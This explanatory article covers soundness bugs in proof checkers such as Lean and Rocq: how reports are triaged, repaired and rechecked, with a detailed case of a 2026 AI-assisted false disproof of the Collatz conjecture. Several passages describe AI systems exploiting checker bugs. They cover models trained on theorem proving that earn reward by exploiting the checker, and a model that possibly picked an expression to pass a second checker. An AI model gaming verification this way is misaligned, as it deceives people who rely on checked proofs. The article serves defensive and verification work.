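# Responding to soundness bugs in proof checkers: disclosure, repair and rechecking of proof libraries

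## What a proof checker guarantees and what a soundness bug breaks

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, down to the axioms. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are three of the main ones. Mathematicians use them to check long arguments, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. CompCert, for example, is a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. As of June 2026, Lean's editor extension had more than 250,000 installations, and over 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on Lean (Lean, 2026).

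In proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, a comparatively small program called the kernel does the final check on every proof. A soundness bug is a defect that lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. Such bugs are rare, but both systems have had them. When one is found, the developers have to confirm it, decide whom to tell, repair the checker, get the repair to users and find out whether any existing proof depends on the defect. How much of this work a bug requires depends on what the kernel guaranteed.

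### From typed text to stored theorem

Take the theorem that 2 + 2 = 4. In Lean it fits on one line:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

The part before `:=` states the theorem, and the part after it gives the proof. Here the proof is a single tactic, `decide`. A tactic is a small program that builds proofs, and this one evaluates the statement to check whether it is true.

The line goes first to Lean's front end, called the elaborator. The user's text is ambiguous, since "2" could be a natural number or a real number, and "+" could be any addition that the imported libraries define. The elaborator resolves these ambiguities and writes out the full statement in the kernel's minimal language. It then runs the tactic `decide`, which looks up a procedure for testing whether two natural numbers are equal, runs it, gets "true", and returns a proof term. This term is a formal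 expression that amounts to "the test for this equation evaluates to true, so the equation holds".

The kernel receives the statement and the term, and runs the test again rather than relying on the tactic's result. If the term proves the statement, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, which holds the definitions and theorems that later proofs may cite. Lean then saves the file's contents in compiled form as an `.olean` file, and any file that imports it loads the theorem without rechecking it.

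Much of this machinery can contain mistakes without doing harm, but a few parts do have to be correct. A bug in a tactic does not endanger soundness, as Lean's reference manual explains, because every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel then checks. The same is true of bugs in most metaprograms, meaning code that runs inside the proof assistant and can build proofs or send declarations to the kernel directly.

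*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of Lean, which also includes a programming language and a compiler. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), Lean 3 had no reported soundness bugs in its whole release history. The Lean 4 developers extended the kernel with fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types (data types that refer to themselves from inside another type, such as a list) and other features, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

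Lean's kernel uses a library to add large whole numbers, because adding them by counting up from zero would be far too slow. A wrong answer from that library is as bad as a mistake in the kernel's own rules.

A proof checker also depends on its runtime, the layer that manages memory while the program runs. A contributor to the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* points out that Rocq's front end shares its memory with the kernel. A sufficiently strange input can make the front end misbehave and overwrite the kernel's data, so in practice the front end must be trusted to some extent, although in theory it needs no trust.

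A proof depends on the compiler only if it uses compiled evaluation. If the user had written `decide +native`, compiled machine code would have run the test and the kernel would have accepted the result as an axiom. This is faster, but the proof would also depend on Lean's compiler and on every library annotation that replaces a definition with a faster implementation. Lean lists this dependence among the proof's axioms. Up to version 4.28 it used a general axiom such as `Lean.trustCompiler`, and since 4.29, according to the documentation of Axiom's *verify_proof*, the axioms have names specific to each theorem. Rocq's fast evaluators are part of its trusted kernel, so a proof that uses them shows no extra axiom.

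### What a proof of False yields

`False` is the name that Lean and Rocq give to a proposition with no proof. Ordinary logic includes the rule that anything follows from it, and the rule is harmless for as long as nobody can prove `False`. Suppose a bug lets one such proof through:

```
theorem bad : False := ...       -- accepted because of the bug
theorem zero_eq_one : 0 = 1 := bad.elim
theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := bad.elim
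```

The second and third lines correctly apply the rule to `bad`, and `P` can be any statement or its negation. If a bug yields only a proof of 0 = 1, the usual proof that 0 and 1 differ turns it into a proof of `False`. People who report soundness bugs therefore tend to submit a proof of `False`, since it demonstrates the bug in one line.

An axiom audit does not reveal the problem with `bad`. The audit command (`#print axioms` in Lean, `Print Assumptions` in Rocq) lists everything a proof relies on, directly or indirectly, that the system accepted without proof. A normal Lean theorem relies on at most three standard axioms. The system recorded `bad` as a proved theorem rather than an assumption, so the audit does not list it.

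Lean users saw the effect in September 2023, when Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, posted a bogus proof of `False` that a metaprogram had slipped into the environment. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran the audit on a theorem derived from it, and Lean reported that the theorem "does not depend on any axioms". Another participant asked whether the command could simply look for proofs of `False`. Buzzard replied that a cheat could prove some other false statement directly. Eric Wieser added that the statement need not be false and could just be something that the author could not be bothered to prove. Such a theorem would be hard to find in a later search of the library for misuse, because neither the theorem nor its audit looks odd.

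### Failures that resemble a soundness bug

Several other faults make a "proved" theorem worthless. They call for different responses, and only one of them requires repairing the kernel.

| Fault | Did the kernel accept a wrong proof? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | No. A placeholder axiom fills the gap | Axiom audit |
| Added axiom | No. The proof holds if the axiom does | Axiom audit |
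| Wrong statement | No. The proof is correct, but for a different claim | A person who reads the statement and its definitions |
| Display error | No. The screen shows something other than what the kernel checked | A separate program that prints the statement itself |
| Declaration that skips the kernel | No. The kernel never received it | A recheck with the same kernel |
| Soundness bug | Yes | A repaired kernel or an independent one |

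Unfinished proofs are easy to overlook. Lean's editor puts a double blue check mark next to a finished theorem even when a lemma it cites still contains `sorry`, the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. The audit detects the missing proof.

No program catches a wrong statement. Some errors are crude. Rute (2025), discussing AI-written proofs, mentions the trick of declaring two contradictory assumptions some way above the theorem, which makes the theorem true of nothing. Other errors are well hidden. In the 2023 thread, Wieser remarked that "2 + 2 = 5" becomes provable if somebody redefines addition on the natural numbers elsewhere in the project. Buzzard had thought a short statement easy to inspect, but Wieser answered that the chain of definitions behind one often runs to thousands of lines.

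Display errors arise between the kernel and the reader. Lean lets users redefine its commands, including `#print axioms`, so Carneiro concludes that nothing on the screen counts as evidence when a proof's author may be hostile.

Limperg's example belongs in the fifth row of the table, although some participants first described it as a soundness issue. Carneiro disagreed, arguing that the logic was unaffected and the metaprogram had only bypassed the check. Within a day, a participant had a prototype that sent every stored declaration through the kernel again, and it rejected the bogus theorem, which supports Carneiro's view. The tool would not catch a real soundness bug, because the same kernel would accept the invalid proof again.

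### Export files and external checkers

An external checker does help, because it is a separate implementation of the kernel's rules. It reads an export file, a plain data file of definitions and proofs in the kernel's language, so it never has to run the author's code. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write external checkers, one reason for Lean's small kernel is that anyone can extract the finished proofs and verify them elsewhere. Lean has a good number of external checkers, including nanoda, written in Rust, and Carneiro's lean4lean, written in Lean. The largest test in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for these checkers, is *Test "mathlib"*, an export file of 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines. When two independent kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. If both contain the same mistake, comparing them may not reveal it, and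 a common mistake is more likely when they share code or when one follows the other's design. Rocq's checker, rocqchk, for example, shares a lot of code with Rocq's kernel.

Lean's *Comparator* takes a trusted file with the statement of a theorem and an untrusted file with a supposed proof. It builds the proof in a sandbox, then uses the export file to confirm that the statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Its guarantee depends on the kernel being correct or, if the user also enables nanoda, a second checker, on at least one of the two being correct.

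### The libraries at stake

Few people prove anything from scratch. They import a library, and a false lemma inside it would support whatever others had built on top.

Mathlib is the shared mathematics library for Lean. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 2.36 million lines and 254,173 declarations (theorems, definitions and the like) that people had written by hand or at least reviewed. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) gave figures of 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, but these include many that Lean generates automatically. About 770 people have contributed to the library, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in. The median theorem is at the end of a chain of 15 references within its own area of mathematics.

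Isabelle's counterpart is the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of separate entries that works rather like a journal. Its *Statistics* page lists 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 325,400 lemmas in 5.42 million lines. The editors keep every entry working with the current release of Isabelle, so a repaired version is routinely run on the whole collection.

The Rocq standard library is more basic. Rocq's *Coq library* page describes finite sets, real numbers, floating-point arithmetic, sorting and strings. Version 9.1.0 takes up 76.6 MB once installed, according to Arch Linux's package *rocq-stdlib 9.1.0-2* (2026). Most Rocq mathematics and program verification is in separate projects. *Extraction and Search in Rocq* (2026) extracts 71,795 theorems and 27,481 definitions from 32 of them.

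Human-reviewed libraries are no longer the largest. Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI systems write with little or no line-by-line review, had 6.5 million lines when Asher and Pellegrino measured it, nearly three times the size of Mathlib.

### Honest and untrusted authors

Lean's manual gives different advice on checking proofs depending on whether their author is honest or malicious. An honest author wants a valid proof but may make mistakes, including mistakes in tactics. A malicious author tries to mislead the user or exploit a bug. The manual also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, regardless of intent. "Untrusted" is a better word for this category, since what matters is whether the reader can rule out such an attempt.

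An honest author could trigger a soundness bug only by accident, which is unlikely. Carneiro observes that soundness bugs tend to be in places the tests don't cover, because the developer never thought of the error. Ordinary mathematics seldom reaches those places, and when it does, the front end often rejects the input before it reaches the kernel. For example, the malformed data type behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 produces an error message when entered as normal source code. If an honest author did get a faulty proof accepted, the theorem would probably still be true, and a new proof could replace the faulty one.

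None of this protects against an author who is looking for the bug. They can target untested cases, use a metaprogram to send the kernel any declarations the front end would refuse, and hide the lines that exploit the bug in a very long file. A single proof of `False` is enough, because every other statement follows from it.

AI systems can learn to exploit bugs in a proof checker without anyone intending it. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on theorem proving, with a reward each time the checker accepts a proof, so exploiting a bug earns the same reward as a real proof for less work. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, who wrote it. Max expects that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator, come under discussion among experienced Lean programmers, and take them at least 48 hours to expose as flawed.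 Thomas, who writes metaprograms for Lean, bets against it. He thinks that an exploit needs conspicuous calls to unusual internal functions, and that an export file lets investigators probe a suspect proof safely from many angles. He doesn't expect soundness bugs to run out, and the two disagree only about how long one could stay hidden. These are opinions backed by a small sum, but Thomas's case is weaker for very large proofs. He concedes that people audit small files well but that an exploit inside millions of lines is a different problem.

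The manual reserves Comparator for high-risk settings such as proof competitions with large prizes. But under the manual's own definition of malicious code, every unreviewed AI library is now suspect too. Some projects took precautions early. In the Equational Theories Project, more than fifty people, many of them strangers to one another, settled some 22 million questions in algebra. The project barred compiled evaluation and ran both a recheck and lean4lean on each contribution. One reason for such checks, according to Bolan and colleagues, is that AI tools might produce proofs that rely on exploits.

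## Judging a report: is the inconsistency real, and whom does it affect?

A report of a soundness bug usually comes as a file that contains a proof of `False`. The cause may instead be an unfinished proof or a declaration that the kernel never checked. Even a real soundness bug may endanger only people who check proofs from strangers. Seven questions distinguish these cases, starting with the quickest to answer, which can settle the matter within minutes.

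1. Does the proof reproduce on a clean copy of the current version? If it doesn't, the developers may have repaired the fault already, or the reporter's installation may be broken.
2. Can anyone reduce it to a short proof of `False`? A short proof settles that the fault is real, and it leaves less code to search for the cause.
3. Which layer fails? The kernel, the runtime, the libraries underneath and the compiler each need a different repair. A failure in the front end alone is usually no soundness bug.
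4. Can ordinary source text trigger the fault, or does it take a metaprogram? If ordinary text is enough, honest authors could have hit it by accident.
5. Does the bogus proof survive export to a file? If not, people who check export files are safe from it.
6. Do external checkers accept it? If they do, a second opinion gave no protection.
7. Which versions have the fault? Users need this to know whether to upgrade, and library maintainers need it to know which old proofs to recheck.

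### Telling a bug from a false alarm

Kurkiewicz (2024) posted a proof of `False` to the Lean forum on 15 June 2024, under the title *not a soundness issue*. His file "proved" by induction that 2n is divisible by 3 for every n, then set n to 1 to get a contradiction. He was running Lean 4.9.0-rc1, a release candidate, and had already noticed that the web version rejected the same file. Another user pointed out that the web version ran the next candidate, 4.9.0-rc2.

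Twenty-three minutes after the first post, Kyle Miller reproduced the problem and ran an axiom audit on the lemma. The audit listed `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands in for a missing proof. A tactic had failed and filled the gap without reporting an error. After Kurkiewicz updated to 4.9.0-rc2, Lean reported the missing error, which was that a chain of equations in the proof established a different statement from the one the lemma needed. Miller guessed that a recent fix to Lean explained the change. The discussion was over in 34 minutes, and the kernel had never accepted a false proof.

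The audit would have been enough here. But a clean audit doesn't confirm a soundness bug, as Limperg's bogus theorem showed. The next easy test is to recheck the proof with `lean4checker --fresh`. According to Lean's manual, this also catches mistakes in how Lean manages the kernel's state, for example when it processes proofs in parallel. If the recheck still accepts the proof, the fault is probably in the kernel or something beneath it.

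In some reports, by contrast, the kernel accepts something malformed, but nobody knows how to derive a contradiction from it. During the review of the repair for #14576, the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a contributor pointed out a data type that the repair did not cover. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* preserves the example. Since no proof of `False` from it is known, the Arena lets checkers accept or reject it and leaves the test out of its soundness scores. Lean's developers later made the kernel reject declarations of this kind anyway.

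The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes under graded labels, including "soundness bug", "possible soundness issue" and "not a soundness bug". The grading is more useful than a single list of security fixes because several of the changes only add precautions. A maintainer who treated all twelve as proven ways to derive `False` would recheck far more than the evidence justified.

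### Six faults in Lean

The table applies the questions to six faults that Lean's developers repaired between July and September 2026. The developers confirmed all six, so the table omits the question of whether the fault reproduces. "Built input" means declarations that somebody constructed to make the checker malfunction.

| Fault | Layer | Proof of `False`? | What triggers it | Survives export? | External checkers | Repaired in |
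|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #14484, unclosed opaque value | Kernel | Yes | A metaprogram in the kernel's own process | No | Comparator unaffected | 4.32.1 |
| #14806, order-dependent equality cache | Kernel | Yes | Built input | Yes | nanoda and lean4lean reject it, two others accept it | 4.33.1 |
| #14807, `is_prop` | Kernel | Yes | Built input | Yes | nanoda accepted it, lean4lean is thought to be free of the bug | 4.33.1 |
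| #14838, reference count overflow | Runtime | Yes | Built input and 18 GB of free memory | Not stated | Safe if they don't use Lean's runtime | 4.33.1 |
| Old GMP library | Arithmetic library | None in the release notes | Unspecified corner cases | Not stated | Catch the error if they don't use GMP | 4.33.1 |
| String slicing | Compiled library code | Yes, with an extra axiom | Ordinary source text with compiled evaluation | No checkable proof | Cannot check compiled evaluation | 4.34.0 |

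Bug #14484 concerns opaque definitions, whose values the kernel checks once and then never unfolds. These values must be closed, meaning they may not contain free variables, which refer to temporary assumptions outside the definition. The kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque definitions.

Patrick Hulin discovered the gap with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Lean's developers judged that it created no new attack vector, because exploiting it required running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways of getting a bad proof accepted. Comparator checks the exported proof outside that process, so its users were safe. That reasoning holds for anyone who follows Lean's advice on untrusted proofs, but it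 is less reassuring for someone who relied on the axiom audit, because the bogus result passed the ordinary kernel check at its strictest setting and showed no axioms, according to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration*.

Bug #14806 was in the kernel's cache of earlier comparisons. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it stored each positive result in a structure that also treated a and c as equal whenever a equals b and b equals c. But the kernel's test is incomplete (it fails to recognise some true equalities), so comparing a and c directly could give a negative result. The result therefore depended on which comparisons had come before. A crafted input used this to build a data type whose induction principle conflicted with the rule for computing with it, and derived `False` from the conflict.

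According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits. The external checker nanoda catches both. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, affected official kernels rebuilt the same faulty induction principle when they replayed the export file, so exporting the proof and running the same kernel again did not help. Checkers that construct the principle in their own way rejected the file, but two lesser-known external checkers, rpylean and nyaya, accept it.

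Bug #14807 affected the Lean kernel's restriction on extracting data from proofs. The kernel needs this restriction because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, even though they could contain different data. A function called `is_prop` decides whether the restriction applies. When it could not simplify an expression far enough to tell, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, so the kernel skipped the restriction.

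nanoda accepted this bogus proof as well, while Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug. That is the reverse of what the two checkers' origins would suggest. The Arena's page on nanoda, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, describes it as an independent implementation. The page on lean4lean, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, warns that it derives directly from the official kernel's C++ code and likely shares some of its bugs. In this case separate authorship was no guide to which checker had the bug.

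One proof of `False` can depend on more than one bug. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* uses the cache problem from #14806 to get a dubious type accepted and the weakness from #14807 to extract data from it. A developer who stopped after finding the cache problem would have missed that the same extraction was possible without the cache. A reduced proof is a good way to find a cause, but somebody still has to check whether each step could be reached another way.

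Bug #14838 was in Lean's runtime, not in the kernel's logical rules. The runtime counts the references to each object to determine when to free its memory. The count had 32 bits, and an input could make it overflow, after which the runtime might free memory that the kernel was still using. According to the 4.33.1 notes in the Lean Language Reference, an attacker could extend this into a proof of `False` on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. A developer triaging the report on a laptop with less memory may therefore fail to reproduce a real bug.

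Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were not affected. The notes on this fault do not mention lean4lean, but it is a Lean program, so it is probably affected too. That would make it a poor independent check for this fault, even though it did well on #14807.

Lean uses the GMP library for arithmetic on large whole numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The developers did not say which bugs they meant. *Overflow in mpz_cmp* (Melquiond, 2020) discusses an older example of this kind of bug, an overflow in GMP's function for comparing two integers, found during formal verification of that function. A wrong comparison inside a kernel could make two different numbers count as equal.

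External checkers also need large-number arithmetic. ammkrn's guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that people who use these checkers are probably trusting a library for it. A second checker protects against a GMP bug only if it doesn't use GMP for its arithmetic.

The last fault in the table is not a kernel bug, as its discoverers said at once. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, described a flaw in a low-level function that cuts a slice out of a string. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. By using ordinary evaluation for one result and compiled evaluation for the other, one can prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction,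 including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed the blue check marks next to the theorem.

The axiom audit exposes this inconsistency because it lists the compiled evaluation as an extra axiom. Anyone who permits only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof, even without knowing about the flaw. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, and fixing the remaining mismatch between the two definitions took five days.

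Such mismatches recur with compiled evaluation. In Rute's 2025 thread, Geoffrey Irving showed that the kernel and the compiler computed different values for a simple 64-bit subtraction, which also gave a proof of `False`. Henrik Böving announced a fix within five hours.

### Who could have triggered them, and in which versions

Most of these faults do not threaten people who write their own proofs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), #14806, #14807 and #14838 all need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for a project that only processes its own code. Rocq had a bug in 2026 that was easier to trigger. According to CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-72705*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, Rocq's check that recursive definitions terminate missed some recursive calls. Plain definitions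 were enough to prove `False`, with no tactics, plugins or unsafe settings, and the axiom audit did not flag the result. No step of an attack would look malicious, though an honest author would still have to write rather strange definitions to trigger the bug.

People who check untrusted Lean proofs now distinguish faults mainly by whether they survive export. Of the twelve kernel changes in Lean 4.33.0, five repair what the developers call a soundness bug or issue. Two of those five affected users of Comparator, unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda. The manual now advises those users to add the `--paranoid` option, which runs several independently written kernels. Lean ships with nanoda, lean4lean and two formally verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron, so it is easy to find out whether external checkers accept a suspect proof.

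A "reject" for nanoda in the Lean Kernel Arena may be a crash, because the Arena does not distinguish between a proof that nanoda rejects and one on which it fails for some other reason. The checker's version also matters, and a report that omits it is hard to use a month later. For example, nanoda accepted the original proof for #14807, but the copy in the Arena rejects a later variant, the Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*.

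The range of affected Lean versions is also hard to determine. For #14806, official versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 accepted the bogus proof in the Arena's tests, but testing those versions does not show when the bug first appeared. With GMP, the Lean version alone does not determine whether a copy is affected, because two copies of the same release may use different versions of GMP.

Secondhand accounts can be wrong about which release contains a repair. VulnCheck lists 4.32.2 as the version that repaired #14484, but Lean's developers had released the repair in 4.32.1. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, told a security mailing list on 2 August that no stable release contained the repair for #14576, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a release with that repair dated five days earlier. A user who believed the warning would have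 installed an unfinished nightly build unnecessarily. The project's release notes are the place to check before acting on such a claim.

### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers record the results of triage in one public file, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, which covers bugs found since version 8.0. The copy that came with Coq 8.20 has 55 entries, not counting a short section on bugs that are probably not exploitable. Six entries describe bugs that were still unfixed. A full entry lists the component, the version or code change that introduced the bug, the affected releases, the release that fixed it, the finder, and a test file or discussion that demonstrates the exploit. It also records whether the bug affects coqchk, the separate checker now called rocqchk, and ends with a risk rating in free text.

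These six entries show the range:

| Bug | Introduced | Fixed | Affects coqchk? | Finder | Risk, as worded in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraints on type levels in template polymorphism | May 2006 | 8.10.0 | Yes | Gilbert | "moderate risk to be activated by chance" |
| Compiled evaluation compares the wrong parts of function types | 8.5 | 8.16.1 | No | Melquiond | "systematic" |
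| Wrong long multiplication on 32-bit machines | 8.10.0 | After 8.10.2 | No | Soegtrop, Melquiond | "critical" |
| Wrong marks for proof irrelevance | 8.19 (8.10 in coqchk) | 8.19.1 | Yes | Gilbert | "low" |
| coqchk checks too little about built-in types | 8.10 | Not fixed | Only coqchk | Gilbert | "none (requires crafted .vo file)" |
| Axiom audit misses an unsafe setting after inlining | 8.6 | Not fixed | No | Gross | "moderate if not using coqchk" |

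The bug in the first row involves template polymorphism, which lets one definition of a data type serve at several levels of Rocq's hierarchy of types. Constraints were missing, in principle, from the day the developers added the feature until the repair in August 2019, thirteen years later. The separate checker accepted the exploit in both versions that the developers tried. Many entries are less complete than this one. Fourteen have no risk rating or only a question mark, and for one bug from 2015 the exploit field reads "lost?".

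At least two of the list's risk ratings assume an honest author. The list puts the risk from the coqchk bug at none because an exploit requires a crafted `.vo` file, Rocq's format for compiled proofs. An honest author would never craft such a file, but a hostile one could, and coqchk is the program a careful user would run on a compiled file from a stranger. The rating would clearly change if it accounted for hostile authors. The assumption is explicit in the entry on marks for proof irrelevance, which rates the risk as low because the necessary code is unlikely to appear in a "non malicious plugin".

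Fifteen of the list's 55 entries make the same assumption, describing the risk in terms of chance, mistake or inadvertent use. That made sense for most of Rocq's history, when the question was whether a mathematician or engineer might trigger a bug by accident. It is still the right question for an old library by trusted authors, and sometimes the answer is yes. Enrico Tassi found one bug by running coqchk on Mathematical Components, a large Rocq library, and it is listed as one that "could be exploited by mistake".

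Other ratings do not depend on who the author is. "Critical" for the multiplication bug means that any large-number computation of the affected kind gives wrong results on a 32-bit machine. The rating for the audit problem depends on whether the user runs coqchk, which rejects the resulting file, not on the author's intentions. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* assesses the same bug for the case of a hostile dependency and also rates it medium severity. A few entries discuss attackers directly, including one on memory corruption that predicts nothing worse than a crash "outside a deliberate attack".

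So a rating of "low" or "none" in Rocq's list often means that honest users need not worry, but it gives no assurance about an untrusted proof. Lean's label "affecting users of comparator" identifies bugs that matter to people who check untrusted proofs, but it doesn't indicate how likely a user is to trigger the bug by accident. A maintainer deciding whether to search an old library and a judge deciding whether to accept an AI-written proof need different ratings for the same bug, and neither project's format provides both.

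## A worked case: the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have failed to prove the conjecture for nearly a century, and extensive testing has never produced a counterexample. Still, a disproof in the summer of 2026 was not absurd on its face because, as Paulson (2026) points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, language models had recently become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures.

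### From publication to patch

On Saturday 25 July 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published CollatzLean, a repository containing a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The usual tests found nothing wrong with it. The proof contained no `sorry`, the axiom audit came back empty, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a version of the external checker nanoda that was about a week old.

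On Tuesday 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and opened a public issue, #14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix, #14577, one hour after the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Leonardo de Moura created Lean and is the chief architect of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it. His colleague Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements before the developers merged it. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2, the stable version with the fix, are also dated 28 July.

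The bogus proof was public for three days before anyone published a diagnosis, and the repair then took less than a day. Three days is longer than the 48 hours in the bet described in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, but those 48 hours start only once experienced Lean programmers are discussing a proof.

On Sunday 2 August, Brossard sent his advisory to a security mailing list, along with a packaged demonstration that proved 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0. He quoted de Moura as expecting more such cases, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

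### The missing check

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested data types. Two harmless types show what went wrong. The first is a box that holds one value and has a number as its label:

```
inductive Box (α : Type) (label : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Box α label
```

`Box` has two parameters, the type `α` of the contents and the number `label`. Its only constructor, `mk`, has a single field, a value of type `α`. No field mentions `label`, so programmers would call it a phantom parameter. A `Box Nat 7` and a `Box Nat 8` each hold one natural number and differ only in their type.

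The second type uses the first:

```
inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | next : Box Chain 7 → Chain
```

A `Chain` either stops or continues with a `Box` that contains another `Chain`. The type is nested because it refers to itself from inside another type.

Lean's kernel doesn't check a nested type in this form. It makes a copy of `Box` with the parameters filled in, called an auxiliary type, and puts the copy in place of `Box Chain 7`. The kernel then checks the two types together, roughly as if the user had written this:

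```
mutual
  inductive Chain where
    | stop : Chain
    | next : ChainBox → Chain
  inductive ChainBox where
    | mk : Chain → ChainBox
end
```

The 7 has disappeared, but the other parameter remains, as `Chain`, because it appears in the field of `mk`. Before the repair, the kernel checked only this rewritten version, so it never checked that the 7 was a number. That is harmless in this example because 7 is a number, but the kernel would also have accepted an ill-typed expression in its place and stored a data type containing it. The rest of the kernel relies on every stored expression being well-typed. Kumar's proof violated that assumption and used the violation to derive a contradiction.

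The repair makes the kernel check the type of these arguments too. De Moura describes the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's rules always required the argument to be well typed, but the kernel did not check this. The repair was much easier as a result, because the developers only had to enforce an existing rule. If the rules had contained a contradiction, the developers might have had to withdraw a feature that legitimate proofs use.

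Because Lean's front end rejects such a declaration, the exploit needed a metaprogram that sent the data type straight to the kernel. Some participants in the public discussion therefore suggested removing or restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided, since an attacker can also write compiled `.olean` files directly or alter the program's memory, both of which bypass the front end. The kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself. Export files strengthen his case, because anyone can write one without running Lean's front end.

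Unlike #14484, the opaque-value bug that the developers had repaired six days earlier, this one could still be exploited after export, because the exported file included the malformed data type in Kumar's proof. The Lean Language Reference confirms that an attacker could exploit the bug even against Comparator. Comparator users who had not enabled nanoda relied only on the official kernel.

### Why nanoda and lean4lean did not help

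nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. The argument in Kumar's proof was a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a structure, such as the first component of a pair. A projection records the name of the structure it applies to, and the old nanoda did not verify that name. It therefore accepted a projection that made no sense. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda's fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, so around 21 July.

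| Checker | Checks the argument? | Finds it ill-typed? | Result for Kumar's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before the fix | No | Never gets that far | Accepts |
| nanoda before its July fix | Yes | No | Accepts |
| lean4lean in July | No | Never gets that far | Not reported, but same gap as the official kernel |
| Current nanoda | Yes | Yes | Rejects |
| Official kernel since 4.32.2 | Yes | Yes | Rejects |

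Most ill-typed arguments would have passed the official kernel and failed in nanoda. This one also passed the old version of nanoda, either by chance or because somebody had chosen an expression that it would accept.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, but that users need current versions of both. The dates support him, since the nanoda fix was about four days old when Kumar published, and a user who installed it that weekend would have seen nanoda reject the proof. However, updating only protects against bugs already found, and nanoda also missed #14807.

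lean4lean needed no second bug, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and lacked the same check. This was awkward, because lean4lean is also the project in which Mario Carneiro is formalising Lean's type theory and proving that the kernel implements it. In July the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says that finishing this part would have exposed the bug, which is plausible, since a proof that the checker rejects every ill-typed declaration cannot go through when the code omits one of the checks. But an unfinished verification offered users no protection in July.

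The developers added the exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena as a permanent test, *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Fifteen of the 19 entries on the test's results page, including nanoda, lean4lean and the current official kernel, reject the file. The official kernel in Lean 4.28.0 accepts it.

### Coincidence or not

Oddly, the proof exploited an unknown bug in one checker and also triggered a bug in another that users had only just learned about. De Moura reports that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Breitner hypothesizes that several discoveries came at about the same time because models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

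Other events that summer support Breitner's explanation of the timing. Patrick Hulin had found #14484 with an AI model earlier in July, and within days of Kumar's proof an AI system at OpenAI found more mistakes in the kernel. Breitner's hypothesis does less to explain why the two bugs fitted together in a single proof. A model that had read the nanoda report could have chosen the projection on purpose. A model that could run both checkers might also have found it without the report, by revising the proof until both accepted it. The postmortem does not name the model or describe what it had access to, so the question remains open.

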